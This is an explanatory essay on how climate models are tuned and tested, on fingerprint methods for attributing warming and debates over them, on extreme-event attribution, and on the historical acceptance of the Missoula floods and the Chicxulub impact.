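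Suppose the world has warmed by 1.2°C while greenhouse gases have added 3.0 watts per square metre of forcing. Dividing the warming by the net forcing gives the warming per unit of forcing.

| | Weak aerosol cooling | Strong aerosol cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenhouse forcing so far (W/m²) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far (W/m²) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Net forcing so far (W/m²) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
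| Warming so far (°C) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Response (°C per W/m²) | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Warming at 6.0 W/m² without aerosols (°C) | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Both models fit the past exactly, but their projections differ by almost 2°C because greenhouse forcing is likely to keep growing while air-quality rules cut aerosols. Aerosol forcing has a large effect in real models too. *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE* reports an experiment in which weakening the aerosol forcing in NASA's model from −1.37 to −0.91 watts per square metre raised the simulated warming from 0.53 to 0.75°C.

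The example uses only the total warming, but the timing of the warming provides more information. Aerosol forcing grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer model of the Earth to reconstruct how a 7°C version of their model would have warmed. With its aerosols unchanged, the 7°C version warmed about 0.5°C too much. When they strengthened the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre, it matched the overall warming but ran too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Several of the very sensitive CMIP6 models run too cold in the same way.

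The timing does not rule out every compensating error. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that a very sensitive model could still follow the record if the geographical pattern of ocean warming had held back global warming more strongly than they assumed.

Newer data narrow the possibilities further. Watson-Parris and colleagues showed this on a simulated planet, with temperatures from a Norwegian climate model whose later warming they already knew. They treated sensitivity and aerosol forcing as unknown and estimated both from the simulated record. With data up to 2014, the estimates of warming by 2050 spanned almost 1°C. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 cut the variance by about half, which narrows the range by roughly 30%, and centred the estimates on the model's actual warming. Real warming will be harder to predict, since the test used one simulated planet and simplified the uncertainties.

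Watson-Parris and colleagues also want every model to have a historical run with aerosols as the only forcing. Such runs would expose some models that match the record because two errors cancel. Only 12 of the 60 CMIP6 models they examined had such a run available.

### Whether the same data can count twice

Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also support it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, disagree. The two philosophers regard tuning as ordinary hypothesis testing, in which each setting of the uncertain parameters is a hypothesis and the data favour some settings over others. They then argue that the same data can favour one model design over another. The probability that a design $M$ gives to the evidence $E$ is an average over its settings $M_i$, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

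$$\Pr(E|M) = \sum_i \Pr(E|M_i)\Pr(M_i|M)$$

Suppose designs A and B each have four settings, all equally plausible in advance. The observed record has a probability of 0.02, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.08 under the four settings of A, and 0.01, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.02 under those of B. Calibration uses the record to compare settings within each design, and here it favours the third setting in both. The record's average probability is 0.15 under A and 0.05 under B, so it also confirms A over B by three to one.

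The averaging penalises flexibility. If a design had forty equally plausible settings, and one gave the record a probability of 0.40 while the rest gave it almost zero, the average would be about 0.01, so the design would get very little credit for having one setting that works.

Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared models with both natural and human influences on climate to models with only human ones, varying the aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity in both. The versions that best fit the temperature record all included natural influences, so the record favoured the models with both. The same record also narrowed the aerosol forcing to between −1.5 and 0 watts per square metre.

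The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to fix the details of a theory support those details but not the general theory behind them. When a data set seems both to fix the details and to support the general theory, he says, part of it fixed the details and the rest tested the theory. Mathias Frisch, also a philosopher, argues that a tuned fit does support a model, but less than an untuned one would. His reason is that success without tuning gives more reason to think that the model represents the important processes correctly. If scientists were already confident of that, the untuned fit would have no advantage.

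Frisch's view seems to fit MPI-ESM1.2 best. Steele and Werndl are right that double use is not logically forbidden, but their calculation needs a list of possible settings and a weight for each. The Hamburg developers searched through cloud formulas by trial and error, and nobody knows what share of the possible settings would have worked.

Steele and Werndl also warn against counting evidence again after it has shaped people's opinions. If developers dropped design B because it fitted the record badly, and a reviewer later uses the same record to compare A with B, the three-to-one ratio gets multiplied in twice and becomes nine to one. In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), Steele and Werndl accept that cross-validation, a common statistical method, upholds part of the rule against double use. The analyst fits a model to most of the data, tests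 it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts left out.

### Confirming a model for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists can confirm that a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, but can't confirm the model as such, because they know from the start that it is wrong in many details. Steele and Werndl adopt her view and give as an example the claim that a model will predict the change in mean surface temperature to within 0.5°C over the next fifty years under a given emissions scenario. The purpose determines which data matter. Most people would accept past temperatures as relevant to that claim, but past rainfall is relevant only if scientists understand how changes in rainfall and temperature are connected.

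On this view, the match between MPI-ESM1.2 and the record may support some uses of the model much better than others. The observed temperature only occasionally left the range of the model's 100 runs, which is some reason to trust its estimate of how much temperature varies naturally. It is a much weaker reason to trust the warming it projects for 2100, when aerosols will probably matter less.

Parker's view requires scientists to decide which kind of past success indicates future adequacy. The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that they often rely on the models themselves to decide this, which makes the reasoning circular.

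### Ancient climates

Modellers have mostly not tuned their models to the distant past, so they can use it to test them. Scientists infer its temperatures from proxies, such as the ratio of oxygen isotopes in ice cores and in the fossil shells of tiny organisms.

The last ice age is the most useful period for testing models with high sensitivity. At its coldest, about 21,000 years ago, the world was about 5 to 7°C colder, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, against 284 before industrialisation. A standard approximation for the forcing is $5.35 \ln(C/C_0)$ watts per square metre, where $C$ is the concentration and $C_0$ the starting level. It gives −2.2 for the ice age and +3.7 for a doubling, so the forcing from the drop in carbon dioxide was a little under 60% as large as that from a doubling, and in the opposite direction. From carbon dioxide alone, a model with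 a sensitivity of 2.8°C should cool by roughly 1.6°C and one with a sensitivity of 5.2°C by about 3.0°C. Forcing from the ice sheets widens the difference. There were no industrial aerosols, whose cooling can offset the extra warming from a model's excess sensitivity in the modern record.

CESM2, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, has a sensitivity of about 5.2°C. It matched the modern record. In the example scores that Watson-Parris and colleagues calculated against observations since 2015, it was one of the two best models for the geographical pattern of the recent climate. But when Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it for the last ice age, it came out too cold. It also came out too hot for the Eocene, a hot period around 50 million years ago. The ice-age run helped trace the high sensitivity to flaws in the model's formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, which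 the modern record had not exposed.

The ice-age failure is stronger evidence than the Eocene failure, because a model that gets the Eocene wrong might have had the wrong inputs. Watson-Parris and colleagues require an ice-age run in their tests but exclude anything older than 800,000 years, because nobody knows the carbon dioxide levels of those times accurately enough.

Even the ice-age test is limited, because the proxies are uncertain and a model's sensitivity can differ between cold and warm climates. MPI-ESM1.2, for instance, has a highly nonlinear response to rising carbon dioxide, according to *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2*. A model could therefore simulate the ice age correctly and still predict too much or too little future warming.

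Other periods test different parts of a model. Six thousand years ago the West African monsoon reached much further north and parts of the Sahara were green. Successive generations of models have produced too little of this extra rain, which suggests that modellers have not tuned them to match it.

### Over-sensitive models and shortcuts to sensitivity

CESM2 was one of the over-sensitive CMIP6 models. In 2013 the IPCC used judgement to correct for its models' faults, but in its 2021 report it used observations to constrain the range for global temperature, so the most sensitive models no longer widened that range. It judged a climate sensitivity between 2 and 5°C very likely. Watson-Parris and colleagues note that the older practice of treating every model as equally plausible continues elsewhere, and that nobody has found equally robust constraints for rainfall, extremes or atmospheric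 circulation.

Researchers can use observations to estimate climate sensitivity through an emergent constraint. They look across a set of models for something measurable today, such as the size of a seasonal change, that is larger in the more sensitive models. They then measure it in the real world and find the sensitivity that corresponds to that value across the models.

The relationship may be an accident of the models in the set. Models from different centres share code, so thirty models are not thirty independent cases, and a researcher who tries enough measurements will find some that correlate with sensitivity by chance. A new generation of models therefore provides an out-of-sample test of the relationship. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues applied constraints developed on earlier models to CMIP6 and found that most of the relationships were weaker. Watson-Parris and colleagues,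 who include Schlund, write that it is still debated how robust such constraints are across generations.

Constraints from recent warming are more directly connected to future warming, though natural variability obscures them more. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues used such a constraint in 2020 and found that the CMIP6 models with the strongest recent warming matched the observations least well.

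### How a test wears out

Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a good model has a 90% chance of passing. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 18. Suppose also that a team with a bad design tries twenty versions and publishes the best. If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Even if a good design were certain to produce a pass in twenty tries, the likelihood ratio for the published pass would be only about 1.6.

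Real versions of a model are not independent, but the test loses value in the same way, and this can happen without deliberate tuning. Before MPI-ESM1.2, the Hamburg institute had long left some aerosol effects out of its models, partly because the simulated warming already looked reasonable. If the match had been poor, the developers might have added them. Watson-Parris and colleagues worry about this leakage of known outcomes, which also affects tests of AI forecasting systems.

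The proposed remedy is to reserve all observations from 2015 onwards for testing. CMIP6 developers mostly finished their work without those data, and anyone who submits a model must declare which data went into it. The protocol calls for flagging the score of any model whose developers used the reserved years. It treats agreement with those years as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model, since the record covers only about a decade.

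The reserved ice-age proxies can also stop being an independent test. Once a test is compulsory, developers will notice when a draft model fails it and change their cloud formulas, as the Hamburg team did when its model ran too hot. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to rotate some of the tests each year and argue that their benchmark will become stronger over time because new observations keep arriving. That is true of the modern record, but each year adds only one new value of global temperature, while the Hamburg team could test a new version of its model overnight.

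## Identifying a cause by its pattern: climate fingerprints

A model can match the rise in global temperature with the wrong mixture of causes, so climate scientists also look for each cause's fingerprint, the pattern of change it produces. They have no second Earth where people never burned coal or oil, so they simulate one. They run a model with each cause alone, record the resulting pattern, and look for it in the measurements.

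Climate scientists distinguish detection from attribution. Detection is the claim that a change is too large for natural variability to explain. Attribution is the claim that the change matches what one cause would produce and does not match what rival causes would produce. Either a brighter sun or more greenhouse gases could produce detectable warming, so detection alone does not show which was responsible.

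### Hasselmann's method

Klaus Hasselmann, a German physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize with Manabe, began to develop the standard statistical method in the 1970s. It treats the observed changes as a weighted sum of modelled patterns plus noise:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \beta_j x_j + u$$

Here $y$ is a list of observed changes, with one number for each place, height or period. $J$ is the number of possible causes, and $x_j$ is the corresponding list that a model produces when only cause $j$ is acting. The weight $\beta_j$ is the factor that scales that pattern to fit the observations, and $u$ is natural variability.

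Scientists estimate the weights by generalised least squares:

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^T C^{-1} X)^{-1} X^T C^{-1} y$$

$X$ is a table with the patterns $x_j$ as its columns, and $X^T$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. $C$ describes the noise, meaning how much each number in $y$ varies naturally and which numbers tend to vary together. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared misses. The generalised version counts a miss more heavily where the climate naturally varies less. Scientists estimate $C$ from control runs, which are long simulations in which greenhouse gases, sunlight and other outside influences stay fixed.

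A weight of 0 means the observations contain no sign of that cause's pattern. A weight of 1 means the modelled effect is the right size, and 0.5 means it is twice as large as it should be. Scientists say they have detected a cause if the confidence interval for its weight lies above 0. If the interval also includes 1, the modelled and observed effects agree in size. The method therefore relies more on a model's pattern than on its sensitivity. A model that warms twice as much as the real world can still have a usable pattern, because the fit scales the pattern down.

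In the last step, scientists subtract the weighted patterns from the observations and compare the remainder with the variability in control runs. If the remainder is much larger than expected from the control runs, the list of causes may be incomplete or the model's climate may vary too little. Allen and Tett (1999) proposed a formal version of this check in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*. In their example, they detected the effect of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined effect of sulphate pollution and ozone loss was less clear.

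### An example with two causes

Suppose greenhouse gases and a brighter sun are the only candidate causes, and there are two measurements in arbitrary units, one at the surface and one in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere.

| | Surface | Stratosphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelled greenhouse pattern | +1 | −1 |
| Modelled solar pattern | +1 | +0.5 |
| Observed change | +0.9 | −0.75 |

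Writing $\beta_G$ for the greenhouse weight and $\beta_S$ for the solar weight gives two equations:

$$\beta_G + \beta_S = 0.9 \qquad\qquad -\beta_G + 0.5\,\beta_S = -0.75$$

Adding them gives $1.5\,\beta_S = 0.15$, so the solar weight is 0.1 and the greenhouse weight is 0.8.

The surface temperature alone gives only the first equation, and any two weights that add up to 0.9 fit it, including all greenhouse, all sun, or half of each. A single global average can't identify the cause for the same reason, and neither can a single misbehaviour by an AI system that several causes could have produced. The stratosphere separates the two explanations here because it would change by +0.45 if the sun caused all the surface warming and by −0.9 if greenhouse gases did.

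Suppose natural variability adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each measurement. The 95% range is then about 0.65 to 0.95 for the greenhouse weight and about −0.08 to 0.28 for the solar weight. Only the greenhouse effect counts as detected, because the solar range includes zero. The greenhouse range is also entirely below 1, so the model somewhat overestimated the greenhouse effect.

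Fitting two weights to two measurements gives an exact fit, which leaves nothing to check, but each cause can also be fitted alone. The best greenhouse-only fit misses both measurements by 0.075, which is within the noise. The best sun-only fit misses the surface measurement by 0.48 and the stratosphere measurement by 0.96, about five and ten times the noise. This poor sun-only fit justifies attributing the change to greenhouse gases.

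### The vertical fingerprint

The signs in the example match those in the real atmosphere. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the lower atmosphere, but in the thin air of the stratosphere it mainly radiates heat to space, so adding more of it cools that layer. Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted this in 1967 from a simple model, and also predicted that the cooling would grow stronger with height. Satellites did not begin measuring the middle and upper stratosphere until 1979, so the prediction could not have been fitted to those measurements.

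In 1996 a study led by the climate scientist Benjamin Santer found the modelled pattern, by latitude and height, in weather-balloon measurements. Balloon records stop 20 to 25 km up, where cooling from human damage to the ozone layer obscures the cooling from carbon dioxide.

Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, extended the search to an altitude of about 50 km, using satellite data from 1986 to 2022. They averaged 32 historical runs of nine models to get the expected pattern across latitudes and six layers of the atmosphere. They calculated how closely each year's observed temperatures resembled the pattern and fitted a trend to the results. They did the same with 4,050 years of control runs, cut into pieces as long as the satellite record, to learn how large a trend natural variability produces.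 The signal-to-noise ratio is the observed trend divided by the standard deviation of the control trends. A ratio above 3 makes natural variability alone an unlikely explanation.

| Layers included | Signal-to-noise ratio, 1986–2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Troposphere only | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| Troposphere and lower stratosphere | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| All six, up to the upper stratosphere | 37.3 to 38.7 |

The ratio jumps because the middle and upper stratosphere cooled by 1 to 2°C, while its natural variations are small and follow patterns unlike the fingerprint. When Santer and colleagues removed the global average change from each layer, which also removed the contrast between warming below and cooling above, the ratio fell markedly. The sun explains this pattern poorly, since a brighter sun should have warmed the upper stratosphere.

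The narrow range for all six layers makes the data look more certain than they are. Santer and colleagues used three combinations of satellite records, but all three share one dataset for the middle and upper stratosphere, because only one group publishes maps of temperature there. Two groups' early estimates differed widely, though they now agree better. The models also simulated significantly more stratospheric cooling than the satellites showed. Santer and colleagues think errors in the forcing are the most plausible reason.

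Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) disputed the fingerprint in *Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a report to the US energy secretary. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) replied in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that the claim was incorrect. As part of their reply, they say that models can reproduce the lower stratosphere's weaker cooling in the early 21st century. The 2023 study attributes this change to the recovery of the ozone layer, which warms the lower stratosphere and offsets some of the greenhouse cooling. The study also found the fingerprint in the UAH record, which is produced by Christy and Spencer, who wrote the 2025 report with three others.

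In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (2025), Santer, Solomon and colleagues estimated that if scientists had been measuring the atmosphere with modern accuracy since 1860, they could have detected human influence in the stratosphere by 1885, despite the eruption of Krakatoa two years before. They also described this result in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. In the troposphere, the signal emerged only in the second half of the 20th century, partly because natural and human patterns look more alike there. The study used only simulated temperatures, so it is evidence about where to look but doesn't further test the models.

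### Natural variability comes from models too

The instrumental record is too short and too affected by human activity to show how much the climate varies by itself over decades, so fingerprint studies estimate this variability, the noise, from control runs of climate models. If the models' climates vary too little, every signal-to-noise ratio in the table is too high.

A ratio of 38 would correspond to a vanishingly small probability if the estimates were exact, but about a hundred 37-year pieces of simulated climate are too few to establish such a probability. The ratio is more useful for judging how wrong the models would have to be to overturn the result. Santer and colleagues calculate that the models would have to understate stratospheric variability more than tenfold, and they found no evidence of such an error. The tropospheric result has a much smaller margin for error, since doubling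 the noise would cut its ratio to between 2.3 and 3.3, around the threshold.

That possibility is not far-fetched for temperatures lower down, because models disagree about how much they vary. Sippel (2021) notes that the observed warming trend is only about twice the standard deviation of natural trends in some of the most variable models. If those models are right, natural variability is highly unlikely to explain a substantial part of the warming, but the explanation is not completely implausible. Sippel's team therefore built a fingerprint designed to work however large a model's natural swings are. It still detected warming from outside influences when they doubled the decade-to-decade variability.

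### McKitrick's objections to the statistics

In a 2021 comment on Allen and Tett's paper, Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist and another author of the report to the energy secretary, criticized the regression itself. Least squares gives trustworthy weights only if the noise $u$ has no systematic connection with the patterns $x_j$. If scientists leave out a cause whose pattern resembles the greenhouse pattern, they will attribute its effect to greenhouse gases. McKitrick argued that the field had never tested this condition, that Allen and Tett had not said exactly what their check on the remainder tests, and that the noise estimates come from models that already assume a strong greenhouse effect.

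A group of statisticians reviewed the method in reply and concluded that it would withstand much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and describe the real noise well. If the runs describe the noise poorly, the weights are still right on average but are no longer the most precise available. The statisticians also defended the check on the remainder as a valid test of whether simulated and real variability agree. Myles Allen replied briefly outside the journal, but according to McKitrick (2023), in *Climate attribution method overstates “fingerprints” of external forcing*, he and Simon Tett had still not submitted a reply to the journal by December 2023.

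McKitrick is right that a missing cause can bias the weights, and the check on the remainder would not necessarily reveal it. But the size of the bias in the greenhouse weight depends on the missing cause's pattern. In the two-cause example, an overlooked natural swing that warmed the surface by 0.3 and did not change the stratosphere would add 0.2 to the solar weight and only 0.1 to the greenhouse weight. To be mistaken entirely for greenhouse gases, it would have to warm the surface and cool the stratosphere equally. Ozone loss cools the stratosphere, but it is a known human cause that scientists can include. Santer and colleagues found no case in the control runs in which the troposphere warmed and the stratosphere cooled at all latitudes for decades.

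A related worry is that any two series that trend upward will seem connected, even if neither causes the other. Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) examined this for global temperature in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?* and concluded that the estimated weights were very likely not an accident of shared trends.

Each modelled pattern is an average of a limited number of runs, so it contains noise, and ordinary least squares then gives weights that are too close to 0. Climate scientists correct for this with total least squares, which allows for errors in both the patterns and the observations. The method requires them to assume how large one set of errors is relative to the other. In 2023, McKitrick tested it on simulated cases in which he knew the true weight. In his simulations, it usually overstated the weight when the human and natural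 patterns were negatively correlated, as they were in the models he examined. Some estimates were large even when the true weight was 0.

Two climate journals rejected McKitrick's paper. Their referees insisted that the size of the errors is known, because averaging $n$ model runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. McKitrick answered that this gives the right ratio of model noise to real-climate noise only if each run is as noisy as the real climate. The statistics journal *Environmetrics* published the paper.

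### How much warming people have caused

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, avoid that assumption by estimating the size of the models' noise relative to the real climate's, which older studies usually assumed were equal. They report that earlier tests rejected this assumption in many regions, which supports McKitrick on this point. They also agree that the older confidence intervals were too narrow.

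They then repeated the global analysis with temperatures from 1951 to 2020, using 696 five-year averages from 54 large areas of the globe. They again detected human influence, with a weight close to 1, and again failed to detect natural causes. Multiplying each cause's modelled warming by its weight gives its contribution. The table shows the 90% ranges for these contributions to average warming in 2010–2020 compared with 1850–1900.

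| Cause | Contribution (°C) |
| --- | --- |
| Greenhouse gases | +1.70 to +2.11 |
| Aerosols | −0.89 to −0.42 |
| All human causes together | +1.01 to +1.25 |
| Natural causes | −0.03 to +0.08 |
| Observed warming | +1.21 |

An earlier analysis with the older method had estimated warming from all human causes at 1.01 to 1.40°C. The new method lowered the top of that range, as McKitrick would expect, but did not change the bottom. This result does not fit his broader conclusion that two decades of detection claims are probably meaningless. His criticism of total least squares also does not apply to the signal-to-noise ratios of Santer and colleagues, who did not use that method.

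Results for individual regions are weaker. Li and colleagues detected human influence in almost every region they studied, but not in New Zealand. The models' response was significantly too strong in north-eastern North America, the Russian Arctic, the Tibetan Plateau and the South American monsoon region, which is further evidence of their errors in regional patterns. When Li and colleagues separated the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols, they could not detect either effect, or that of natural causes, in the South American monsoon region.

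*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) continues a series that updates the global estimate each year. The series estimated human-caused warming at 1.36°C for 2024, compared with an observed 1.52°C in a year that El Niño had made warmer.

### Single extreme events

People often ask whether climate change caused a particular heatwave or flood. A single event has no trend to compare with a pattern, so researchers usually estimate the probability of an event at least as severe in today's climate ($p_1$) and in a simulated climate without human influence ($p_0$). They report the ratio $p_1/p_0$, which is how many times more likely human influence has made such an event.

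Suppose a region's average summer temperature varies with a standard deviation of 1°C, and the climate has warmed by 1°C. The probability of a summer 3°C above the old average has risen from about 0.13% to about 2.3%. Warming has made such a summer about 17 times as likely, although it accounts for only one of the three degrees.

Both descriptions are correct, and researchers have seemed to disagree when they were using different ones. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team concluded that it was mainly natural and another that it would probably not have occurred without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two findings were compatible, because the first team had studied the size of the heatwave and the second its frequency.

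The ratio is also sensitive to natural variability. If the standard deviation in the example were 1.2°C instead of 1°C, the ratio would fall from 17 to about 8. Researchers have little data to settle which value is right, since an extreme event may have no precedent in the record. They also have to decide which area and how many days count as the event, usually after it has happened, and different choices give different ratios.

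Confidence also varies with the kind of event. A warmer climate directly makes heatwaves hotter, and models represent this fairly well. Storms and droughts depend more on winds and the paths of weather systems, which models simulate less reliably. Some researchers, including the atmospheric scientist Theodore Shepherd, therefore take the weather pattern as given and ask how much hotter or wetter warming made the event. This gives a firmer answer about a storm's severity but leaves open whether a city should expect such storms more often.

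## Traces of single catastrophes in the geological record

Geologists also attribute single events to causes, but they usually have to work from traces in the rock, without measurements from the time. Twice in the twentieth century, someone explained such traces by a sudden catastrophe, met years of disbelief and turned out to be right. These cases have made it easier to argue that the next rejected catastrophe hypothesis will also turn out to be right.

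### Constant laws and constant rates

People who tell these stories usually blame uniformitarianism. The British geologist Charles Lyell, who began publishing his *Principles of Geology* in 1830, argued that geologists should explain old rocks by causes still at work today, and that those causes had always acted with about the same energy. In 1965 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that the word covered two claims. Methodological uniformitarianism is the claim that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places, and substantive uniformitarianism is the claim that the rates or conditions of geological change have stayed the same.

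Any inference about the past assumes that physical laws have stayed constant. A geologist who takes fractured quartz as a sign of impact assumes that quartz broke in the same way 66 million years ago as it does at a nuclear test site. Whether rates have stayed constant is an empirical question, and human experience is poor evidence that they have, because written records cover only a few thousand years and some events happen once in a hundred million. A geologist who thinks catastrophes are rare gives each one low prior odds, which strong evidence can overcome, but one who rules them out starts from odds of zero, which no evidence can raise.

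Dresow (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, disputes Gould's view that Lyell got the claim about rates into geology by passing it off as part of the claim about laws. Dresow argues that Lyell's early readers saw the difference. Roderick Murchison, for example, accepted constant laws but maintained that much more intense causes had acted in the past. Dresow also argues that uniformitarianism was a minority view in the United States by the 1920s, when the dominant theory there involved periodic upheavals of the crust. So Lyell's doctrine can't be the whole reason American geologists rejected a catastrophic flood in that decade.

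### Bretz's flood

In 1922 J Harlen Bretz of the University of Chicago began taking students to the Columbia Plateau in eastern Washington State. Wind-blown silt covers much of the plateau's basalt, but in long tracts known locally as scabland the silt is gone and the rock is cut by canyons, basins and dry waterfalls. Channels split, rejoin and cross the ridges between valleys, and mounds of gravel shaped like river bars stand high above the valley floors. In 1923 Bretz proposed that one immense flood from the edge of the ice sheet had formed this landscape.

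*The Spokane Flood debates* (Baker, 2008) recounts how Bretz then named a result that would have refuted his flood hypothesis. The water must have left through the Snake and Columbia valleys, so the hypothesis was wrong if they showed no sign of great flooding. He followed the flood's deposits down those valleys as far as Portland, Oregon. At Wallula Gateway, the gap where all the channels converge, the water had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river. A colleague calculated that nearly two million cubic metres of water had passed through the gap every second.

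Bretz did not know where the water came from, but suggested that a sudden warm spell or a volcano erupting under the ice had released it. On 12 January 1927 the Geological Society of Washington devoted a whole meeting to his hypothesis, and scientists from the US Geological Survey came with prepared criticisms. W. C. Alden, who had never visited the area, objected that the hypothesis required too much water in too short a time. James Gilluly calculated that neither a warm spell nor a volcano could have supplied enough water for the flood.

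Oscar Meinzer thought that the Columbia River, swollen by ordinary meltwater, could have cut the channels gradually. The Quincy Basin was hard to explain this way because its four great outlets have floors at nearly the same height. A flood that filled the basin would have spilled through all four at once. Meinzer had to suppose that the river cut them one at a time and that later earth movements happened to bring them level.

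Baker thinks geologists resisted Bretz's flood hypothesis because Lyell's influence limited the explanations they would consider. Their objections were mostly about water, time and field relations, and Gilluly's was correct, since Bretz soon gave up both sources of water he had proposed. But Alden's confidence about ground he had not seen suggests that he gave such a flood very low prior odds. Baker knew Bretz and took several stories about people's motives from him, so his account may favor Bretz.

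The water had come from Glacial Lake Missoula in Montana, which Joseph Pardee of the US Geological Survey had described in 1910. The lake formed when the ice sheet blocked a river, and it held about 2,000 cubic kilometres. Pardee suggested it to Bretz as the source in 1925, and Bretz had accepted this by 1928. At the rate calculated for Wallula, about 160 cubic kilometres a day, the lake would have emptied in less than two weeks, but nobody had yet shown that the ice dam failed suddenly.

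Richard Foster Flint of Yale developed the most serious rival explanation. In 1938 he interpreted the gravel mounds as the remains of terraces cut by "leisurely streams with normal discharge". He supported this by citing scabland along the Snake River in Idaho, where he knew of no proposed flood.

Pardee presented the missing evidence in June 1940, at a meeting in Seattle where nobody expected a speaker to support Bretz. He had found coarse gravel ripples up to 15 metres high and up to 150 metres apart on the floor of the old lake. Slowly draining water could hardly have made them, so they were very strong evidence that the dam had failed suddenly. Pardee did not say where the water had gone, but members of his audience connected it to Bretz's flood.

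Bretz returned to the field in 1952 with new survey maps and found giant ripples on many of the gravel mounds, including one that Flint had described as a river terrace. In 1968 Harold Malde showed that a different giant flood had scoured Flint's example in Idaho. Most geologists had accepted the scabland flood by then, though Flint's 1971 textbook still gave it only one sentence. Bretz had argued for a single flood, but *The Missoula Flood*, from the Colorado School of Mines, puts the number at probably more than 25 and perhaps as many as 89.

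### The asteroid

The case for an asteroid at the end of the Cretaceous began with an attempt to measure how long the thin boundary clay in Italy had taken to form. The physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, hoped to use iridium as a clock, because meteoritic dust brings it to the sea floor slowly and fairly steadily. Instead they found the excess iridium described in Cleland's main example. Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, reported increases of about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand.

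Cleland, as Turner recounts, uses this accident to argue that successful prediction rarely decides whether scientists accept a claim about a past event. That fits the discovery of the iridium, but not what the team did next, which was to test another explanation, a nearby exploding star. Such a star should have left plutonium-244 in the clay, but they found none, though they could have detected less than 10% of the expected amount. It could also have produced iridium with an unusual mixture of isotopes (versions of an element that differ in mass), but the mixture matched ordinary iridium to within 1.5%. The team settled on an asteroid only after these tests.

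They estimated its size in four ways:

| Method | Diameter |
| --- | --- |
| Iridium in the Italian clay | 6.6 km (14 km from the Danish clay) |
| Frequency of asteroid collisions, matched to the spacing of mass extinctions | about 10 km |
| Thickness of the boundary clay | 7.5 km |
| Dust needed to darken the sky, scaled up from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa | consistent, but too rough to give a figure |

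The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The iridium and clay estimates both use 22% as the share of debris that reached the stratosphere, a figure the team took from the Krakatoa eruption because it had no better one. The collision estimate is based on the assumption that impacts caused the extinctions.

The predictions were riskier. The hypothesis implied that the boundary clay came from the dust cloud, so it should differ in composition from the clay above and below it, and it did. It also implied that dinosaurs and marine plankton died out together. Magnetic measurements in New Mexico seemed to show that the dinosaurs had lasted longer, but Alvarez and colleagues predicted that the measurements would prove wrong. Members of the New Mexico team later revised their readings, which removed the conflict. The asteroid should also have left a crater about 200 km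 across, although Alvarez and colleagues thought it had probably struck the ocean, where the crater might never be found.

The main rival explanation was volcanism in India, where eruptions built the Deccan Traps lava fields over roughly a million years around the extinction. In 1983 researchers found iridium in particles from the Hawaiian volcano Kilauea, so volcanism could explain some of the iridium. But long eruptions should have produced a gradual rise in iridium, and the Italian rock shows a steady background and then an abrupt jump. Defenders of volcanism, including Charles Officer and Charles Drake, replied that the iridium was spread through too thick a layer of rock to have been deposited in an instant. Their opponents answered that burrowing animals and currents mix sediment after it settles.

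Shocked quartz, which Bruce Bohor's team reported from the boundary in Montana in 1984, was harder to explain with the volcanic hypothesis. The Deccan lavas mostly flowed out quietly, and eruptions of that kind would not be expected to produce shocked quartz. Officer and his allies argued that violent eruptions elsewhere could have produced it, but volcanic quartz lacks the multiple intersecting sets of fractures found in the boundary grains.

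In 1981 Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, two geophysicists working for Mexico's national oil company, reported a huge circular structure under the Yucatán coast, but the report attracted little notice. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand, Penfield, Camargo and others identified the structure as the impact site, partly from shocked quartz in old drill cores. The Chicxulub crater is about 180 km wide, close to the predicted size. In 2013 Paul Renne's team found that the impact and the extinction happened within about 32,000 years of each other.

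The volcanic hypothesis was compatible with a crater, but a crater of this size and date would have been a coincidence. If asteroids 10 km across strike about once in 100 million years, the chance that one would land within 32,000 years of an unrelated extinction is about one in 1,600. It is much more likely that eruptions like the Deccan's would coincide with an unrelated extinction, because lava outpourings on that scale start every few tens of millions of years and last about a million, so one is under way a few per cent of the time.

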